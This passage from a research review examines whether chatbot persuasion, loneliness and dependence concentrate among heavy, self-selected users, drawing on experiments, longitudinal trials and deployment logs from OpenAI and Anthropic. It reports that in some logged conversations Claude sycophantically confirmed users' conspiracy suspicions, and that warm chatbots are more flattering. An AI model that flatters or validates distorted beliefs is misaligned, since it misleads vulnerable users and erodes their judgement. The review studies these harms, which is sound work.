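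Alternatively, someone who has read a hundred articles in favour of charter schools may not respond to one more because the first hundred have already persuaded them. Single-exposure experiments measure the effect of the next article, which can be close to zero for a heavy consumer even if the total effect of their reading is large. The same would be true of the two-hundredth conversation with a chatbot.

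### Asking for a price

Srinivasan's draft of February 2026 replaces the choice between two options with a price. Participants state the lowest payment they would accept to watch a one-minute advertisement, and the computer then draws a payment at random. Anyone whose price is below that payment watches the advertisement and receives the amount drawn, while anyone whose price is higher doesn't take part. Participants have no reason to lie, because their price never affects the amount they receive. Misstating it could only leave them watching for less than they would really accept or missing a payment they would have accepted.

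A lower price indicates that someone is more willing to watch, so researchers can compare effects across levels of willingness. Because they learn every participant's price before assigning any advertisement, they need only a third as many people as a design with a choice group to estimate effects on the more willing and less willing halves with the same precision.

In September 2025 Srinivasan recruited 883 Americans and offered nearly all of them a dollar to watch an advertisement. The 823 who accepted saw one for gun control, one against it, or one about texting while driving. The advertisement against gun control lowered support for gun control by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was 0.39 points among the third most willing to watch, 0.39 among the middle third and 0.34 among the least willing third, so in this experiment the average was a reasonable guide to the effect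 on people who would choose to watch.

The advertisement for gun control had no clear average effect on support or priority. But the third of participants most willing to watch it ranked the issue 0.33 places higher among five issues after watching it (95% confidence interval: 0.01 to 0.66). The estimates were 0.13 places for the middle third and zero for the least willing third. Srinivasan concludes that the advertisement works only on the people most likely to watch it, and that the average effect doesn't show this.

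That would be a small example of the pattern in the concentration view, but the evidence for it is thin. The interval for the most willing third barely excludes zero. The difference between the most and least willing thirds is 0.33 places with a standard error of about 0.25, so it could easily have been chance. It is also unclear how well the price measures interest in the advertisement. Someone might accept ten cents because they are curious about gun policy or because they need the money. Prices rose only modestly with how often people said they skip advertisements.

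Srinivasan objects more generally to designs that offer a choice between two options, because the result can depend on what the other option is. Suppose the audience for a right-wing article is divided equally into Republicans, moderates and Democrats. Republicans are eager to read it, moderates are only mildly interested, and Democrats don't want to read it. The article moves only moderates, by 9 points, since Republicans already agree with it and Democrats distrust the source. These numbers are invented, but the example follows one of Srinivasan's.

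If the alternative is a funny article, the moderates choose that, and only Republicans choose the political one. The estimated effect is zero on selectors and 4.5 points on everyone else. If the alternative is to sit and do nothing for five minutes, the moderates also choose the political article, and the estimated effect is 4.5 points on selectors and zero on everyone else. The same article and audience would lead one researcher to conclude that selectors resist persuasion and another to conclude that only selectors are open to it.

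De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem in their pretests. When they offered several entertainment options, so many people chose one that the study would have needed a far larger sample than they could afford.

For chatbots, the alternative could matter even more. Someone who would ignore a chatbot on an evening out with friends might talk to it for three hours on an evening alone. In an experiment that offers a choice between a chatbot and a dull questionnaire, many people who would have watched television at home would choose the chatbot and be counted as selectors. In the concentration view, selectors are people with poor alternatives, so a researcher studying them has to know what those alternatives are.

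### Paying people to change their habits

The experiments described so far involved a few minutes of reading or watching. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) used television viewing records to find regular Fox News viewers and paid some of them to change their viewing habits for a month. According to the journalism magazine CJR (2022), these people watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, rarely watched CNN, and nearly all identified as Republicans.

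In September 2020 Broockman and Kalla offered 304 randomly chosen Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and quizzed them regularly on the content. The other 459 viewers in the experiment carried on as usual. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that the paid viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. They learned a lot about the subjects CNN covered, and their attitudes on those subjects became more moderate. Skepchick's *Study* (2022), a blog post about the experiment, adds that they became more likely to disapprove of Donald Trump and to agree that Fox probably wouldn't report a serious mistake by him.

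People can therefore avoid a source and still be open to persuasion by it. These viewers averaged about half an hour of CNN a month or less before the experiment, and some would probably have watched none if nobody had paid them. When such people stay away, the source loses the influence it would have had on them, as the discount view holds. Restoring that influence was also expensive, at about $350 per viewer over four weeks (5.8 hours a week at $15 an hour). According to Skepchick, the paid group slowly drifted back after the payments stopped, although one blog post is weak evidence on how quickly that happened.

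In a talk that PolitiFact covered, Broockman said that partisan media are powerful partly because their "consumers don't want to watch alternatives". The experiment gives this some support. One more Fox article might have had no effect on people who already watched 14 hours a week, but a month with less Fox and more CNN changed their views. Their usual choice of news may have been sustaining those views. The experiment can't separate the effects of watching more CNN and watching less Fox, because participants were paid to do both.

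The concentration view also holds that exposure leads people to seek out more of the same, and one experiment in *Dynamic Persuasion* allows a small test of this with news. Baum and colleagues assigned some participants an article from Fox, MSNBC or the Food Network, then invited them back a week later, when some of them could choose a source. The first article made no significant difference to which source people chose the second time, and only about a third of people chose the same source in both weeks. However, one short article is a very small dose of exposure.

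Baum and colleagues also tested whether two articles persuade people more than one. They could not tell, because no combination of first and second article had more than 148 readers. They calculated that even the simplest version of the test would need about 12,000 people if the second article were as persuasive as the first, and more if it were less so. It would be cheaper to look for a cumulative effect among people with far more exposure, such as some chatbot users.

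### Choosing an AI and getting a stranger

The closest equivalent with AI conversations is *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, so many people got a partner they hadn't asked for. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the combined analysis included 944 people.

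People who chose the AI and were given it rated the conversation as more empathetic and enjoyable than people who talked to a human did. People who wanted a human but were given the AI rated it about the same as people rated humans, though they were somewhat more satisfied. Shi and colleagues had a language model score the AI's replies for empathy, and the scores did not differ between people who had chosen the AI and people who hadn't. The difference in ratings therefore seems to come from how people received the replies.

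People who choose an AI for emotional support, then, do get more out of it. This is selection on gains, as the concentration view would expect of a companion chatbot. But the benefit was a better conversation, and the AI was not arguing for anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who feel better understood also believe more of what they hear.

Shi and colleagues also asked whom participants would choose next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. This looks like strong evidence that talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one again, and the researchers describe the choice as path-dependent, meaning that past experience shapes it.

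The result looks weaker given participants' initial preferences. The group sizes in the analysis imply that about 68% of the people assigned to the AI had wanted an AI, as had about 62% of those assigned to a human. The share wanting an AI therefore rose by about 2 points after a conversation with the AI and fell by about 17 after a conversation with a human. Most of the gap seems to come from people finding that talking to a stranger was better than they had feared, or from their initial preference for the AI having rested on untested expectations of humans. The result doesn't show that five minutes with an AI made many people want to talk to one again.

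However, people who had wanted a human but were assigned the AI thought much more highly of its emotional support after the conversation, about as highly as people who chose the AI had beforehand. An assigned conversation can therefore lead some people to choose a chatbot in future, so the share who would choose one may soon change.

Conlon and Schwardmann came closer to Srinivasan's method in their experiment on small decisions. They asked participants, with real stakes, whether they wanted to talk to an AI about a task, and then assigned the conversations at random. Each participant did ten tasks, some with a chatbot and some without, so the researchers could compare the same person's decisions with and without AI. This removes much of the noise from differences between people. But the chatbot had no position to promote.

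No published experiment appears to have compared a chatbot's persuasive effect on people who would choose to talk to it with its effect on people who wouldn't, though researchers already have everything they need to run one.

### How to test a persuasive chatbot

For a campaign's chatbot, the cheapest design is to randomise people after they have chosen to chat. Researchers could run an advertisement like the one Chen and colleagues ran on Meta, wait for people to start typing, and then connect half of them to a chatbot that argues for in-state tuition and half to one that talks about something else. Everyone in both groups has chosen to chat, so the difference between the groups is the effect on selectors, and researchers don't have to divide by the tiny share of people who start a chat.

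With a standard deviation of 25 points, about 200 people would be enough to detect a 10-point effect 80% of the time, instead of the 3.6 million that a choice group would require. Detecting a 3-point effect would take about 2,200 people, and recruiting them would cost less than $6,000 at the $2.64 that Chen and colleagues paid for each person who wrote a message. Some would leave before answering the final question, which would bias the comparison if more people left the persuasive chatbot than the other one. Asking the question inside the conversation could reduce this risk. Running the same two chatbots on a paid panel would show whether selectors change their views more or less than the average participant.

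Experiments on companion chatbots need a different approach, because an advertisement for a single conversation won't attract the same people as a companion chatbot would.

1. Researchers recruit 5,000 adults for a study of how people spend their evenings, without mentioning AI. They separately recruit 1,000 people who already talk to a chatbot for more than an hour a day. They ask everyone about loneliness, trust in AI and what they would otherwise be doing.
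2. Each participant states the lowest payment they would accept for a twenty-minute conversation with a chatbot, or the most they would pay to have one. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a similar method with AI assistants. Participants bid for a weekly subscription under rules that rewarded honest bids, after two checks that they had understood.
3. The researchers randomly give each participant one of two chatbots. Both are friendly and talk about whatever the participant likes, but one also argues, when the subject allows, for a harmless claim, such as that a short walk before a difficult decision leads to a better choice.
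4. The chatbot stays available for a month, and participants use it as much or as little as they want. The researchers then measure belief in the claim and how many people have started taking the walks.

The researchers randomly assign what the chatbot argues, but participants decide how much to talk to it, so the difference in outcomes between the two versions depends partly on that choice. The researchers could compare that difference between people who would pay for a conversation and people who would have to be paid to have one.

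If adjusting for people's earlier answers reduces the standard deviation to 15 points, researchers could split the 5,000 into fifths by price. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points between the effects on the keenest fifth and the most reluctant fifth. The keenest 1% would again be too few to study, so the heavy users need their own sample. With 1,000 of them, the study could detect an average effect of about 3 points.

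Experiments on harmless claims are a poor guide to how people come to believe that their coworkers are plotting. People may accept what a chatbot says about walking but still check what it says about their colleagues, or they may be much easier to convince of something they already fear. No ethics board should let researchers test this by assigning lonely people to a chatbot that encourages their suspicions.

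## Studies that follow chatbot users over weeks

Researchers can follow people who already use chatbots, give other people a chatbot to use daily, or pay users to stop. The view that self-selection concentrates the risk requires three things to be true of these people: susceptible people use chatbots more than others do, more use changes their beliefs more, and those changes harm them. Most long studies measure loneliness and attachment to the chatbot, and few measure beliefs, so they provide the most evidence about who uses chatbots heavily.

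### Heavy use in a four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people finished. Each person was randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose.

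The researchers let participants talk to the chatbot for as long as they liked instead of assigning an amount of use. Daily averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28, with a mean of 5.3.

People who talked to the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally, meaning they felt they needed it and disliked being without it. This held after the researchers adjusted for people's earlier scores, but the differences were small. Each extra standard deviation of daily use was associated with a loneliness score 0.03 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, and a dependence score 0.10 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants' starting loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77.

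People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. This seems to fit the concentration view, in which the people most exposed to chatbots are also the most susceptible to them. But the researchers asked about trust only at the end, so a month of growing attachment could have produced it. People who had used companion apps before the trial were also more dependent on the chatbot.

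None of this shows that heavy use made anyone lonelier. Random assignment makes the text and voice groups alike at the start, apart from chance, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the chatbot. But time spent talking wasn't randomly assigned, so people who talk for twenty minutes a day may differ in other ways from people who talk for two. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day removes only part of this problem. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and the analysis would count that person as a heavy user who grew lonelier.

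The random assignment allows a rough check of whether more use makes people dependent. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so if it does, they should have been more dependent. But at equal amounts of use, their dependence score was 0.11 points lower, which probably outweighs whatever the extra time added. The check is rough because the engaging voice also changed what the chatbot said, and its advantage shrank among people who used it most.

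### Does loneliness lead to use, or use to loneliness?

Three explanations could each account for the link between heavy use and loneliness, but they predict different results when researchers survey people repeatedly or take the chatbot away.

| Explanation | Repeated surveys | Taking the chatbot away |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness leads to use | Lonely people later use chatbots more, but heavy use does not predict later loneliness | Loneliness stays the same, or rises if the chatbot was a comfort |
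| Use leads to loneliness | Heavy use predicts later loneliness | Loneliness falls |
| A shared cause, such as a break-up or depression, leads to both | Both rise, and whichever reacts sooner seems to come first | Loneliness stays the same, or rises if the chatbot was a comfort |

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. They surveyed them four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated later used chatbots more for company, and people who used chatbots more for company felt more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, loneliness predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict later loneliness.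 The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, though Folk and Dunn urge caution about both findings because their analyses were exploratory.

Something else could also cause both chatbot use and loneliness. Researchers at Aalto University interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had started when they were lonely or grieving, or when a relationship ended. In the same project, Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. A break-up can make someone download an app that night and become steadily lonelier over the next three months, and in a survey the app use would seem to come before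 the loneliness.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year. People who used it intensively at the start were likely to still be using it intensively a year later, and to use it more for companionship and tell it more about themselves. The concentration view predicts this because it holds that exposure leads to more exposure, but a lasting fondness for chatbots would produce the same pattern.

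Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. The two were linked indirectly, through use at the time of the second survey. That survey also measured well-being, so a bad year could have caused both the heavier use and the lower well-being. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, but the researchers measured this only in the second survey, so it is unclear which came first.

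### Taking chatbots away and handing them out

A trial that withholds AI avoids this problem. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw people in person more often. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations.

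This is the best evidence so far that using AI contributes to loneliness, but it is weaker evidence that the harm is concentrated among heavy users. People who spent the most time with AI each day gained no more from stopping than lighter users did. People with the oldest accounts did gain more, perhaps because they had lost the habit of asking other people for help.

Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Without ChatGPT, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Replacing those small exchanges with ChatGPT might make someone a little lonelier, but that is a different process from confiding in a chatbot every night.

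The payments may also have affected the answers. People in the two-week group received $80 if they stayed off AI, while the one-day group received $5.71. But if the money had simply cheered people up, their emotional state should also have improved, and it did not. A more serious limitation is that everyone in the trial had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week. The users the concentration view describes might well have refused.

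Trials that give people a chatbot have found little effect on loneliness in either direction. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-year students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence diary entry every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted each other became less lonely. The chatbot was no better than the diary at easing loneliness, although students' mood was less negative after using it.

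In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to Replika or played word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among 183 people, and that the word games were more habit-forming. A trial that small would usually miss an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Unless the analysis adjusted for starting scores, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

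Several studies suggest that lonely people benefit from chatbots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2026) found that AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that using AI for company was associated with lower loneliness among older adults in Guangzhou, especially those with few human connections. But among people who used AI for company, those who were more dependent on it were lonelier.

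A large Japanese study cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* found that the positive link between companion use and well-being was strongest among the loneliest people. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among users with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. Comparisons between users can't settle this disagreement, because people who turn to a chatbot for support may already be worse off than equally isolated people who don't.

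*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and found that feeling supported by AI predicted lower loneliness later on. It also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which in turn predicted more loneliness. These are only associations, but they suggest that feeling supported by AI could both reduce and increase loneliness in the same person.

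### A month with a warmer chatbot

Chatbots can also vary in how strongly they invite a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal calculations to create five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and personal. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters or debate British policy.

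In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People with a warm version nevertheless felt sadder when each week's conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship. This combination of fading liking and growing attachment resembles the pattern psychologists see in some forms of dependence.

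Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as growing sadder at parting with the chatbot while liking it less. That figure is not alarming in itself, because about a quarter of people would show this pattern if both measures rose or fell at random. Comparing versions of the chatbot gives better evidence, since chance variation affects them all alike. For every 23 people assigned to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. For people who also discussed personal matters with a warm version, it was one more in every 11, compared with people who debated policy with a cold version.

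People became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, and the warmest version put them off. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had little effect on attachment. After four weeks, the warm versions had neither improved nor damaged people's emotional or social health.

This trial supports part of the third link, since some people grew attached to a chatbot that did them no measurable good. It does not show severe harm, and because the researchers assigned the chatbot's warmth, it gives little evidence about who would choose a warm one. The researchers also did not randomly assign the number of conversations. They ran a separate study in which 1,506 people had only one, but people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

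### Do beliefs keep moving?

Establishing the second link requires evidence that people's beliefs change more as they have more conversations with a chatbot. Findings about loneliness and emotional dependence don't show this, because someone can become attached to a chatbot without changing their opinions.

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. In the study, 770 Italian adults each talked to the same chatbot about the same topic once a week for four weeks, for a total of 3,080 conversations. The topic was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how strongly they held their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

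People's conviction ratings mostly stayed close to their previous ones, and those who began highly convinced rarely moved to a lower category. If the effects of conversations simply added up, people should have moved more. Suppose each conversation weakened a person's conviction by 5 points, and the effect faded at the rate in Chen and colleagues' tuition experiment. Conviction would then be about 12 points lower after the fourth conversation than after the first. Someone at 95 after the first would be at 83 after the fourth, below the study's highest category, which starts at 90.

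But three features of the study limit what the inertia can tell us:

- Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation. If that conversation had a large effect and the next three had none, the ratings would look just as steady.
- The chatbot replied to the participant's own opening statement. If it often agreed, a rating that stayed at 95 could reflect reinforcement, which counts as persuasion on the wider definition.
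- In the early rounds, the website offered participants ready-made replies that questioned the chatbot or told it that it was wrong. A companion app is unlikely to do that.

Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of how much people said their opinions had changed. This agrees with the assigned experiments, in which people who trusted AI changed their opinions more. Some participants also reported more influence than others week after week, which is what we would expect if self-selection concentrates the risk. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and people who trust AI may be more willing to say that it influenced them, so the word "only" in the paper's title is too strong.

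Kirk and colleagues found that after a month, people who had talked to a warm version of a chatbot believed more strongly that AI is really conscious than people who had talked to a cold one, by about 5 points out of 100. In the study with a single conversation, the difference was less than 1 point and could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that the belief shifts only with repeated conversations.

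The difference could also come from when people were surveyed. People in the month-long trial answered right after their last conversation, while people in the other study answered about a month after their only one. That single conversation could have moved the second group by 5 points on the day, with the effect fading before they answered. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of a political conversation's effect also fades within a month. To tell whether the effect builds up over repeated conversations or is larger only because the last one was recent, researchers would have to survey both groups the same length of time after their last conversation.

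The evidence so far fits effects that level off after the first conversation at least as well as effects that build up. But it comes from ten-minute conversations and weekly exchanges of ten messages each, so it can't rule out that effects build up in someone who talks to a chatbot about one suspicion for two hours a night. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed people for only about two weeks, which is too short to show whether changes strengthen or fade with months of use.

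### How attachment could lead to persuasion

According to the concentration view, attached users are easier to persuade because they talk to the chatbot more, trust it more and hear from fewer people who might disagree. There is some evidence for each of these routes, but no study has tracked one through to a changed belief.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested how sycophancy affects close relationships. After three weeks with a sycophantic AI, people were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When they could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood. Someone who suspects a coworker and asks the AI instead of a sister doesn't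 consult the person most likely to say that the coworker is harmless.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than people who debated policy, and the gap grew from 7 to 10 points over the month. Reliance meant wanting to talk to the AI about problems and using its information or advice. Taking advice is a form of influence, but the advice may have been good, and personal conversations offer more advice than policy debates.

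Warmer chatbots also tend to be more flattering. On a standard test of sycophancy, Kirk and colleagues' model scored 37% at the coldest setting they tried and 89% at the warmest, though they used a narrower range of settings with participants. A chatbot that people grow attached to may therefore also agree with them too readily.

Loneliness predicts more chatbot use, and trust predicts more influence, but nobody has yet shown that lonely people are easier to persuade. Even if they aren't, they could be influenced more because they have more conversations, provided the effects add up. If the effects level off after the first conversation, loneliness would add little to a person's risk unless it also made each conversation more persuasive.

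Kirk and colleagues collected much of the data a direct test would need. They randomly assigned the chatbot's warmth and, in policy debates where the AI argued for one side, recorded participants' support before and after each conversation. If people assigned a warm chatbot grew more attached than those assigned a cold one, and their views also came to shift more, attachment would be a plausible reason. Researchers could also check whether the gap was widest among people who were lonely at the start.

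### Who drops out

Long studies lose people, and the people who leave may differ from those who stay.

| Study | Started | Finished | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | 2,539 | 981 | 39% |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | 2,028 | 1,820 | 90% |
| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI or one day | 625 | 500 | 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues, about a year | 1,182 | 439 | 37% |
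| Carrillo and colleagues, four weekly conversations | 2,545 invited | 814 | 32% |

Fang and colleagues removed participants who skipped the daily task for three days in a row or averaged fewer than ten messages a session. Those rules would mostly remove light users, including anyone who tried the chatbot and got bored. Because of these exclusions and the $100 payment for finishing, the remaining participants are a poor guide to how many people would keep talking to a chatbot without being paid.

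Zhang and colleagues had the opposite problem, because the heaviest users at the start were less likely to return for the follow-up. About 60% of the original sample had left the survey platform by then, so most of the loss may have had nothing to do with chatbots. People with lower well-being were more likely to return, which makes it hard to tell which way the losses bias the results. The researchers adjusted for both patterns, but they couldn't adjust for heavy users who dropped out after their lives got much worse between the surveys for reasons that the first questionnaire didn't cover.

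In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, which had $80 at stake. If mainly people with busy social lives left the one-day group, the rest of that group would look lonelier, and giving up AI would seem to help more than it did. Reweighting the data to account for the dropouts gave similar results, but reweighting corrects only for differences the researchers had measured.

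Kirk and colleagues kept nine in ten participants, and dropout did not differ between versions of the chatbot, so their comparisons are the least exposed to bias from dropout. But their participants came from the general population and had conversations of only five to ten minutes. Even in Fang and colleagues' trial, the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day.

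## Usage logs and case reports from deployed chatbots

Some people talk to a chatbot for hours every night, far longer than researchers have asked participants to in any experiment. Chatbot companies have records of these conversations, and researchers, psychiatrists and lawyers have collected some of the ones that ended badly. These records are the best evidence about the effects of very heavy use. But these people chose how much to use a chatbot, and there is no control group to show how they would have fared without one.

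### How unequal use is

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, identified people who, on at least one day, were among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to it aloud. To protect privacy, no human read the conversations, and the researchers used automated classifiers instead. Each classifier was a language model instructed to look for one thing, such as a request for emotional support.

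Phang and colleagues examined about 6,000 heavy ChatGPT users who spoke mainly English. For most kinds of emotional content, the majority of these users showed it in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. Only the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. For example, if everyone had the same number of conversations, and nine tenths of users showed emotional content in 1% of theirs and the remaining tenth in 30%, that tenth would account for about 77% of the emotional conversations. The paper does not report what share of all ChatGPT messages the heaviest users send.

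In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours without a break, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. If 2% did so every day, they would contribute at least 3.6 minutes to that average, or about a quarter of all the time teenagers spend on ChatGPT. Their share could be much smaller if most of them had only one long session.

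People also choose whether to use voice or text with a chatbot. In a sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most kinds of emotional content were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. But when the four-week trial assigned people to voice or text, emotional content was not clearly more common among voice users. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

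There is less evidence that heavy use reinforces itself. Among heavy users with at least 14 days of data, emotional content mostly stayed level or declined, although it rose in a small group. Some decline was likely anyway, because people entered the study on an unusually heavy day. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in people's lives caused the rise. Isolation also doesn't predict heavy use very well. In the trial, people with less social contact at the start used ChatGPT more, but the correlation was −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in use.

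### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress. The last column applies them to the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages | People per week, if the older rate still holds |
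|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added to get a total. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

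The rates are more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods and users changed. Making ChatGPT's replies safer would not necessarily lower them, because they count people whose own messages show signs of distress, however well ChatGPT responds. The number of people can also grow without any change in the rate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. At the same rate, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

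A weekly figure also isn't enough to work out how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total is 840,000 if the same people show signs every week, but it could be many millions if they are mostly different people.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic researchers looked for a broader kind of harm in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find those that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the person afterwards. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding help, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

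According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 to distort moral judgements, and about 1 in 6,000 to distort actions.

These averages combine topics with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations. If thousands more programmers signed up, Claude's average rate would fall, but the risk to people asking about their marriages would stay the same.

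When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them and rarely by making something up. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were following them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED", and the users then described larger conspiracies. These cases closely resemble the earlier example of the user who suspected coworkers of plotting.

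Sharma and colleagues also found signs that people had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. Some people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent messages that Claude wrote, then come back to say that the words didn't feel like their own. The researchers consider these rates a lower bound, because many people never return to report what happened. However, the classifier may also have counted some people who already held the distorted belief before they talked to Claude.

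Users in the worst conversations resembled the people the concentration view describes. The researchers rated four traits: vulnerability (such as being in a crisis), attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, and 1 in 1,200 showed severe attachment. Disempowerment potential was generally more common when each trait was more severe. Signs that people had actually been affected were most strongly associated with attachment and treating the AI as an authority.

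Some of this association may be artificial, because the same model rated the user's traits and the potential harm from the same transcript. For example, a user calling Claude "Master" could have raised both ratings. Most conversations with moderate or severe dependence involved someone with at least some human support, and about a quarter involved someone whose other sources of support had collapsed.

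In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief also gave more favourable ratings than average, while people who regretted an action gave less favourable ones. Training on such ratings could therefore encourage disempowering behaviour, as it did in the experiment with "gameable" simulated users. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer and helps steer training. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, selecting the replies the model scored highest did not much change how common such replies were.

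Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have been relying on Claude more, or they may have used the rating button less often to complain about basic mistakes because Claude made fewer of them.

### A rate per conversation is not a rate per person

Sharma and colleagues found that 0.076% of conversations with Claude severely distorted the user's beliefs. At that rate, if 10,000 people had 100,000 conversations in a week, 76 of those conversations would be severely distorting. If 76 people had one each, 0.76% of users would be affected. If two people had 38 each, only 0.02% of users would be affected, but each would average more than five such conversations a day.

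The concentration view predicts something like the second case. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which case is closer to the truth because they did not follow users across conversations. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limitation in its safeguards, which mostly work on individual exchanges.

OpenAI's figures are a little more informative because they include rates for both users and messages, but they don't show whether the people in distress are also the heaviest users. The published rates would fit if the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania sent as many messages as everyone else and about one in seven of their messages showed those signs. They would also fit if these users sent ten times as many messages and about one in seventy showed the signs.

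### What classifier errors do to rare categories

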